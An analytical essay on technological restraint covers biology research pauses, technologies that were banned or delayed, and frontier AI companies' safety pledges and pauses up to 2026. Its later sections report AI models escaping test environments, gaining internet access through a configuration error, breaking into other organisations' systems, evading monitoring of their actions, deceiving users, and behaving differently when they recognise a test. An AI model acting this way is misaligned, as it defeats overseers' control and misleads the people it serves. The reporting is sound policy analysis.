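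Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than some scientists had feared, whereas researchers studying the bird flu virus H5N1 already knew it was deadly. It rarely infected people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That year Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported making versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that an accident could start a pandemic, or that someone could use the published methods to cause one deliberately.

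In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind, and later extended it to about a year. Few laboratories had the equipment and permission to do the work, so outsiders knew which ones to watch, although no inspector enforced the pause. During the pause, a US advisory board that had wanted the two teams to withhold key details changed its mind, and both teams published in full. In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over in countries that had decided on safety conditions. Researchers in the United States, or with US funding, still had to wait for government rules.

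This pause held, but it did not settle whether the experiments were worth the risk. At Asilomar, scientists could expect further research to show how dangerous recombinant DNA was. In the flu dispute, both sides agreed that a pandemic would be terrible but disagreed about how likely an accident was and how much the experiments would help prevent a natural outbreak. The scientists who had paused their work also decided when to resume it, and they had careers in the field.

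The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects, and the NIH later let about half of them continue. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews. Federal funding gave the government strong control over university laboratories, but no control over laboratories funded privately or by other countries.

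In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for what his order called "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a microbe more harmful or more transmissible. The pause would last until the government wrote a new policy, due within 120 days. The order also ended American support for such work in China and Iran, and violators could lose federal funding for up to five years. By July the NIH had suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, and many scientists complained that they couldn't tell what the order covered. The government missed its September deadline for the new policy.

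That dispute shows why Berg's narrow list was useful. Researchers in 1974 could tell fairly easily whether an experiment was on it. But "gain of function" can describe many kinds of routine work, and whether an experiment counts as dangerous depends on a prediction about what the altered microbe will do. An overly broad rule stops useful research, but researchers can get around one that is too narrow by changing the experiment slightly.

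### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many biological molecules can come in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite version of these and every other such molecule.

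Other living things recognise and attack bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so human immune systems might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought nobody could build one for at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

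Some of them had worked towards this goal themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had received a grant to lay the groundwork for a mirror cell and gave up the project because of the risk. Her loss makes the warning more credible, but it was small compared with what a company would lose by giving up its main product. No patient depended on a mirror bacterium, no company sold one, and few scientists had built careers on making one.

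The warning exempted work on individual mirror molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Scientists disagree more about a mirror ribosome, the machine that would build mirror proteins. It could make those drugs much cheaper to produce but would be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou is trying to make a mirror ribosome, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against stopping this kind of research. The argument about how far to go continued at conferences in Paris and Manchester that year. The scientists' recommendation had no legal force, so a laboratory with its own money could ignore it.

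Restraint is easier at such an early stage because most of the people who would lose from it have not yet committed themselves to the field. Once a field has companies, specialised staff and customers, each has a reason to resist a ban. More groups can also do the work, so more of them must keep to any agreement, and the unilateralist's curse becomes more severe.

Stopping early means deciding when people know least about the danger. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but cannot yet foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are clear, change has become expensive. Mirror life is an unusually good candidate for early restraint because the possible harm is enormous and scientists can pursue most of the known benefits without building a whole organism.

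### Where AI differs

The biological pauses held when researchers could tell which experiments to avoid, few people could do them, and stopping meant giving up little. It also helped that scientists expected to resume most of the work under safer conditions. The Biological Weapons Convention banned work according to its purpose, so a government could pass off weapons work as civilian research. The Soviet Union violated the treaty because its leaders saw a military advantage in cheating and could hide the weapons work.

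Frontier AI has very few developers, which should make a pause easier to organise than it was in 1974. But those developers don't need to publish their work to benefit from it. A biologist who secretly broke the 1974 pause could not claim credit for the discovery, whereas an AI company could use a secret model to write software or speed up its next round of research. AI also has no funder like the NIH that pays for most of the work and wants it done safely, and its investors mostly profit from speed. Berg doubted that a meeting like Asilomar could settle disputes where people had strong economic interests.

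Biologists could also make their experiments safer by using weakened bacteria, then check that the precaution worked by releasing the bacteria into a test environment and counting the survivors. AI companies have borrowed the idea of matching precautions to danger, but their tests are less reliable because an AI model, unlike a bacterium, can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. An AI pause is therefore less likely to end as the recombinant DNA pause did, with a safety measure that most researchers trust.

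In February 2025 scientists returned to Asilomar for a conference called The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology, whose subjects included the use of AI in biology. Mirror life was still at an early stage that AI had long since passed. Amodei's view that 2023 was too early to slow down fits one half of Collingridge's dilemma. The other half also applies, because by the time he asked for a slowdown, Anthropic had investors and large contracts to satisfy. Fully automated AI research might still be easier to restrict than models that customers already use. But if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, investors are already funding it.

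## Technologies that were held back

Most of the biologists who paused their work expected to resume it. A fatalist can accept every such pause and still say that someone will eventually build whatever people can build. This is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows a path of its own and shapes society more than people's choices shape it. If the fatalist is right, restraint can change only who builds a technology and when.

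### The case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend this view almost without qualification in *The future of AI is already written*. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate entire jobs, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. Their main evidence is that inventors often reach the same idea independently. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern way of making aluminium.

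These examples show that a technology rarely depends on one inventor. But all four men were trying to invent something, and nobody was trying to stop them. We can't infer from their success what happens when most of the people able to build a technology decide against it.

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explains why such a decision might not last. Responding to an old saying that technology merely opens a door, he told the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours in 2025 that military and economic competition "forces us through". Any group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if another group becomes richer or stronger by adopting it, the rest have to copy that group or lose resources to it. In his view, people can make real choices from year to year, but over centuries the technologies that spread are the ones that help their users compete.

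Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who brought the country's gunsmiths under central control and paid them not to make guns. Japan went on making some old-fashioned matchlocks, so Dafoe exaggerates when he says it lost the technology, but it did fall far behind. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demonstrated his cannon, and within about 15 years Japan had a new government determined to modernise. Its restraint had lasted two centuries largely because the sea kept rivals away. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, similarly argue that leaders do more to speed up the adoption of technology when they fear attack or coercion by other states.

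Dafoe's argument applies mainly to technologies that give their users a large advantage, and he accepts that military competition is weaker now than it used to be. Barnett and colleagues also narrow their claim when they discuss apparent exceptions. They say countries could give up nuclear power because other fuels work about as well, and that human cloning would take decades to make any country more competitive. Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that nobody could disprove this reasoning, because whenever people decline a technology, a determinist can say it must not have offered a decisive advantage.

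The objection is fair if the determinist judges the advantage only after seeing what happened, but the claim can be tested if they judge it beforehand. Barnett and colleagues propose nuclear weapons as the true test. The result is mixed, because nine countries have nuclear weapons and dozens of others could probably build them but haven't.

Barnett and colleagues also concede that bans can delay a technology. They treat this as a minor point, but people who want to slow AI development rather than abandon it are seeking only a delay.

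### Which cases people remember

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of new technologies, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate how often restraint has worked because they overlook the weapons nobody built. Few people have heard of Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or of the radioactive "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up. Those who do know about an abandoned technology may wrongly assume that it could never have worked.

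Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, but many still need proper investigation. Some of the technologies may have failed because they were worse than the alternatives. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but early batteries were also heavy and limited the cars' range.

AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay on slowing down AI, has made a smaller collection of candidate cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. According to the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then chose promising ones to study. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three they investigated: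 solar geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists more than a dozen they did not, including human genetic engineering and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

This method exaggerates the power of restraint, because the researchers looked for cases where restraint seemed to have worked. If people had resisted only 20 of every 1,000 tempting technologies, a list of those 20 would still look impressive. Forgotten cases of successful restraint bias the evidence in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

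It is also hard to tell how tempted anyone was to develop these technologies. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt its own examples. Geoengineering, for example, might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but a company could not easily charge for cooling the climate.

### Cloning and embryo editing

In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, after 277 attempts. Many countries then banned cloning people. The United States never passed a federal ban, and a 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning was not binding. Even so, there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a person.

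Biology may no longer be the main obstacle to human cloning. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced two healthy cloned monkeys, though producing them took 21 surrogate mothers. A clinic that tried this with women would cause many failed pregnancies and serve very few customers, since infertile couples can already use IVF or donors. Human cloning is therefore an exception to the claim that people build whatever they can, but a weak example of people holding back from something they want.

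Editing the genes of an embryo could be more useful, because the change passes to later generations and might remove an inherited disease from a family. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos in a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos that became twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already wash his sperm to prevent him from passing it on.

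Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. The norm failed to stop one determined scientist, and the world learned of the breach quickly because he wanted recognition. A clinic that wanted only paying customers would have more reason to keep such work secret.

In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, began work on embryo editing, saying they would study its safety before attempting a pregnancy. Since 2015 Congress has prevented the US drug regulator from considering trials of edited embryos. The evidence so far suggests that restraint has delayed embryo editing by some years, and investors now have a reason to want the delay to end.

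### Ozone-depleting chemicals and blinding lasers

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were already a large business when governments restricted them. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in CFC production and was later amended to require a nearly complete phase-out.

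The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and, later, stop selling to them. They restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. An outsider lost little when few countries belonged, but it lost more suppliers and customers as others joined, until it was better off joining too. In terms of the two-player games, the trade measures lowered T, the payoff for carrying on while others hold back, and a large enough reduction in T turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

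The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and money to help them replace ozone-depleting chemicals. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. It also helped that DuPont, the largest producer, could keep its market by selling replacement chemicals.

Breaches of the CFC ban could be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after China cracked down on illegal production.

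Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The United States had been developing lasers that could blind people, and a Chinese company had put a portable one on sale. The ban has no inspectors. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep those that measure distance, damage sensors or dazzle people temporarily. The ban took away little military power, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him too.

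### Solar geoengineering and nuclear power

The most discussed form of solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. The AI Impacts essay puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. It also describes a circular argument in which opponents block even small experiments because nobody has shown the technology is safe.

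Researchers at Harvard planned to release up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon to see how the particles behaved. In 2021 they cancelled a test flight in Sweden that would not have released any dust, after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

Private companies were less cautious. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launched balloons containing sulphur dioxide from Mexico without asking the government, which responded by announcing a ban. The company went on to sell "cooling credits" for launches in the United States. In 2025 an Israeli-American company, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop its own particles and the equipment to spread them.

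Opposition to geoengineering stopped university researchers who published their plans and listened to objections, but not entrepreneurs who cared less about academic approval. Nobody has yet attempted geoengineering on a scale that would noticeably cool the planet. A taboo can weaken quickly when it depends on a few respected people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years, according to AI Impacts.

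Some countries have given up nuclear power after using it for decades. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and in 2011 voters rejected a return to nuclear power. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Nuclear power continued elsewhere, and France went on getting most of its electricity from it.

Restrictions on building reactors also slowed their improvement. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity made new plants cheaper by a roughly constant percentage, as later happened with solar panels. From about 1970, public opposition and stricter rules led companies to build fewer plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. High costs then discouraged construction further.

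### When restraint was a mistake

Many energy researchers think that closing working reactors early was a mistake, because much of the replacement power came from coal and gas plants, whose pollution kills people. AI Impacts estimates that resistance to nuclear power causes 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year in the countries concerned and costs them $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025.

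Medical research offers clearer examples. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to quickly test whether a vaccine works. The first such trial of a covid vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts thinks earlier trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. The estimate is uncertain, since factories would still have needed time to make the doses.

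Grace gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The US drug regulator banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Nobody knows whether trials in that period would have produced a working vaccine.

The AI Impacts essay traces some of these mistakes to the way people judge regulators. A regulator who approves a harmful product takes the blame, while one who blocks a useful product rarely does, because nobody can identify the people the product would have saved. This imbalance makes restraint easier to maintain, even when it is a mistake. AI regulators would probably face it too.

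### What the cases have in common

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and the last row applies the same questions to frontier AI.

| Technology | Immediate reward | Capable actors | Visibility of breaches | Substitutes | Form of the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small | Many laboratories, in principle | High if a child takes a DNA test, otherwise low | IVF and donors | National bans and a non-binding UN declaration | No confirmed case |
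| Heritable embryo editing | Small so far, possibly large later | Many laboratories and clinics | Low unless someone talks | Embryo screening for most inherited diseases | National bans and professional norms | Delayed, with three known births |
| CFCs | Large, for an existing industry | Dozens of countries | High, through air monitoring | Other chemicals | Binding treaty with trade measures | Almost entirely stopped |
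| Blinding lasers | Small | Advanced armies | Fairly high, through eye injuries | Guns and dazzling lasers | Binding treaty without inspections | Stopped before wide use |
| Solar geoengineering | Small for companies, possibly huge for the world | Several states and a few companies | High on a large scale, low for one balloon | Cutting emissions, which works slowly | Scientific norms and scattered bans | Delayed, with private ventures under way |
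| Nuclear power | Moderate | Dozens of countries | Very high | Coal, gas and renewables | National laws | Stopped in some countries, continued in others |
| Frontier AI | Very large | About five leading companies, with others close behind | Low | Existing models, for many uses | Mostly voluntary promises | Undecided |

Worldwide restraint has held best for cloning, CFCs and blinding lasers. People who held back in these three cases had an acceptable alternative, so they gave up little. Cloning and blinding lasers were never very profitable. CFCs are the only case in which countries worldwide abandoned an established business, and that took a binding treaty, trade restrictions, payments to poorer countries and replacement products.

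Other conditions seem less essential. Dozens of countries had to cooperate on CFCs, so restraint doesn't require a small number of actors. It doesn't always require a worldwide treaty either, since restraint on human cloning has held without one. Being able to detect breaches helps only if someone is willing to act on them.

A good substitute makes a harmful technology easier to ban, but someone still has to impose the ban. Engineers knew in the 1920s that alcohol could do the same job in petrol as lead, which is poisonous, but companies sold leaded petrol for decades. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

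One well-documented exception is enough to disprove the claim that people will build everything they can, but six hand-picked cases cannot show how often restraint works. The cases are also so few and so different that several explanations fit them equally well. A better test would start with the technologies that experts considered promising in, say, 1970 and follow all of them, including those that spread without resistance.

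The cases are also weak evidence against Dafoe's argument. None of the six technologies would have given a country a quick and decisive advantage over its rivals, so competition never put much pressure on those who held back.

### How frontier AI compares

AI's immediate rewards are far larger than those of the other technologies in the table, and they go to the companies that build it rather than to the public at large. If AI greatly increases a country's wealth or military strength, then by Dafoe's argument other countries would face strong pressure to adopt it too. Breaches of any restriction would also be hard to detect, because a training run looks much like ordinary computing from outside the data centre.

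The main advantage in restraining AI is the small number of frontier developers. Whether substitutes are available depends on what a rule forbids. If a slowdown bound every developer, customers could go on using existing models, much as people went on buying refrigerators after the CFC ban. But a company that slowed down alone could lose customers to a rival.

A partly successful restriction on AI could still be inadequate, for two reasons. First, a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, so restraint in most countries would not help if another country built it. By contrast, two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a country that closes its own reactors removes a share of the risk. Second, limits on sales might slow AI less than limits on reactors slowed nuclear power, because an AI company can learn from a model that it never releases.

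The evidence that technologies can be delayed is more encouraging than the evidence that they can be banned permanently. The ban on strep A trials and the taboo on geoengineering research both lasted for decades. Amodei wants only an extra year or two, although neither of those fields had investors who expected rapid growth.

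## What AI companies have promised and done

AI companies have written most of the limits on frontier AI themselves. A company can promise to slow down or hold back a product, but usually nobody outside the company can enforce the promise. To judge such a promise, it helps to ask what triggers it, what the company gives up by keeping it, who can check it, what happens if the company breaks it, and what the company did when the promise was triggered.

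None of the main pledges sets a penalty for a breach, so the table covers the other four questions.

| Pledge | Trigger | Cost of keeping it | Who can check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | A careful rival is close to building AGI | The company's main business | OpenAI decides | OpenAI has not publicly invoked it |
| White House commitments (2023) | None, apply from the start | Small | Anyone, where companies publish evidence | Companies met about half of one study's criteria |
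| Anthropic's scaling policy (2023) | A model outgrows its safeguards | A stop to training | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in 2026 |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | A risk the company calls intolerable | Giving up a model | Anyone can see the policy, but the company judges the risk | 12 of 20 companies published a policy by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's revised framework (2025) | A model reaches a danger threshold | Waiting for safeguards | Mostly OpenAI | OpenAI may relax it if a rival is careless |
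| Anthropic's revised policy (2026) | Inadequate safeguards and a significant lead | Part of the lead | Mostly Anthropic | Anthropic has since delayed models while at or near the front |
| White House Accord (2026) | None, apply from the start | Small | Outside auditors | Too early to judge |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait (2026) | A new model advances the frontier | A few days of research | Anthropic | Too early to judge |

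A company that breaks a public promise can lose staff and customers, and people may sue it for misleading them. But it can avoid most of the legal risk by rewriting the promise before having to keep it.

### Early promises

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be a better than even chance of success within two years. Keeping the promise would take one competitor out of the race at its most dangerous stage, but OpenAI decides which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are to AGI.

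Anthropic has the most obvious claim to that description, since former OpenAI staff founded it to put more weight on safety, but the claim is disputed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A company that doesn't want to stop competing can find a reason like this to think its rival doesn't qualify.

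OpenAI's first well-known act of restraint came in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, for fear that people would misuse it. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, from the blog Tech Trenches, reports that the company released the model in stages over the rest of the year. By August two graduate students had trained and published their own copy, so OpenAI's restraint could delay access to such a model by only a few months.

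In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The signatories called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly.

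The March 2023 open letter asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but most of the people who signed it had no training run to stop. No leading company announced a pause. Musk, who signed the letter, had registered xAI that same month, and by May Google was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Altman criticised the letter in April, though he also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. OpenAI may have partly done what the letter asked only because it had no such run planned, and outsiders who don't know a company's plans can't tell whether it is holding back or just between projects.

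In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models and to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. None of the commitments required a company to slow its AI development.

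In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights well, but it has given outsiders no evidence of this.

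At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies defining the level of risk they considered intolerable, and four more joined later. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. This is a promise to stop, but each company sets its own level and judges whether it has reached it.

A dispute in 2025 showed how little happens when someone says a company has broken a promise. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a detailed safety report about a month later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that the first version was experimental and that it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

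Some supporters of these policies never expected them to bind companies tightly. They hoped that once several developers had adopted a practice, lawmakers would find it easier to require it of all developers. That has partly worked, since California now requires large developers to publish safety policies.

### Promises with an exit

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for its most dangerous models. OpenAI may now relax its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

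The argument for this clause is sensible, since a company protects few people by withholding a dangerous capability that criminals can already get from another company. But if several developers adopt the same clause, one careless release could lead them all to weaken their safeguards, with each keeping its own only slightly stronger than those of the company below it. The duty to announce any change helps, because outsiders would at least see the decline.

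Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 originally had no such exception. The company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards its policy required. Because those safeguards were ready in time, the release did not test whether Anthropic would keep its promise to pause.

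In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy so that the company would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. *The Voluntary Brake* describes the new version as a move away from a hard stop and towards a flexible system of roadmaps and reports. It compares a frontier company to a pilot under pressure to take off, with no control tower able to stop the flight. In this analogy, passengers would want a checklist that someone else can enforce, however sincere the pilot is.

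Kaplan reasons as the basic games predict a company level with its rivals would. A modest promise that a company will keep may also be worth more than a bold one it would abandon under pressure. But frontier companies are usually only months apart, so the exception could apply most of the time. The promise also lapses when the race is close, which is when teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take the most risk.

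### The employee statement

In July 2026 employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that has 1,171 signatures. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several senior people at Google. The signatories said that companies were close to automating AI research and that society might need a way to "buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work.

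The statement sets no condition that would trigger a slowdown, and nobody who signed it promised to slow down. Its value lies in what rivals can learn from it about each other, since cooperation in a stag hunt depends on trust. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for coordination before the government got involved.

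Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within weeks, OpenAI unilaterally paused some of its training for a short time.

### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) said the slowdown covered both releases and development. OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far.

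Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. It also halted external cybersecurity evaluations. By then it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters, according to Fortune (2026).

Both companies also built systems that can stop a model automatically. OpenAI's system alerts its safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and pauses the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. An automatic trigger is better than a promise to use good judgement in one respect, because nobody has to make the difficult decision to stop as a deadline approaches. OpenAI can still change the settings, and outsiders might not know.

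OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the company stopped training all its most capable models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the internet, which the company then closed. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

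The public learned of this pause a week after it began, when The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported it on 27 September. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training more than three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival willing to hold back for as long as OpenAI did would have had outdated information about the pause for most of October.

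Outsiders got some access to OpenAI's internal systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research reviewed them earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

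In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without human help. But it did worse on alignment tests and was more likely to deceive users about its actions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

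This decision followed poor test results, so OpenAI acted before the model could harm the public. It is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it looks, because customers don't want an agent that misleads them either. Jain described a trade-off between a model that stays within its instructions and one that gives up too easily, which affects product quality as well as safety. OpenAI had released another flagship model by 18 November.

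### How rivals responded

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with an employee's access. Second, democratic governments and industry would manage the pace of development together. Third, the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI (2026).

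Embedded evaluators address a weakness in Anthropic's reporting that Amodei admits. The company publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete. METR had already begun working inside Anthropic in August and stayed until late October. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, also from Tech Trenches, Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A company may have good security reasons for such redactions, but they leave the public relying on METR's judgement rather than its evidence.

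There was less agreement about speed. Mark Zuckerberg, Trump and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not accept the call to slow down, according to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026). ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg suggested a general slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Musk replied that "Dario is right", without committing xAI to any action.

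Google kept up its pace. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero". *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026), which reports on the interview, lists four new Gemini models in recent months. Kavukcuoglu partly credited AI that helps build its successors, the process Amodei most wants to slow, but Kavukcuoglu said people would continue to oversee it. According to ynet's *גוגל מורידה את הכפפות*, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China responded to Google's releases by speeding up their own.

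Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, the Accord calls for internal safety controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei writes that it also recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators. No court can enforce the Accord, though Trump called it "morally binding".

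The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments because an outside auditor can look at evidence that a company would not publish. It also includes Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies had promised less than Anthropic or OpenAI. But no audit finding would oblige a company to stop anything, and no Chinese developer signed.

Rival companies started using evaluators and auditors within weeks, but they did not copy slower development. Amodei's Race to the Top can therefore be expected to spread checks of this kind, but not a slowdown.

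### Delays taken in advance

Anthropic's longest delay came before any of these pauses. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei listed this first among nine commercially costly decisions in a reply he posted to a critic in October. He thought Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

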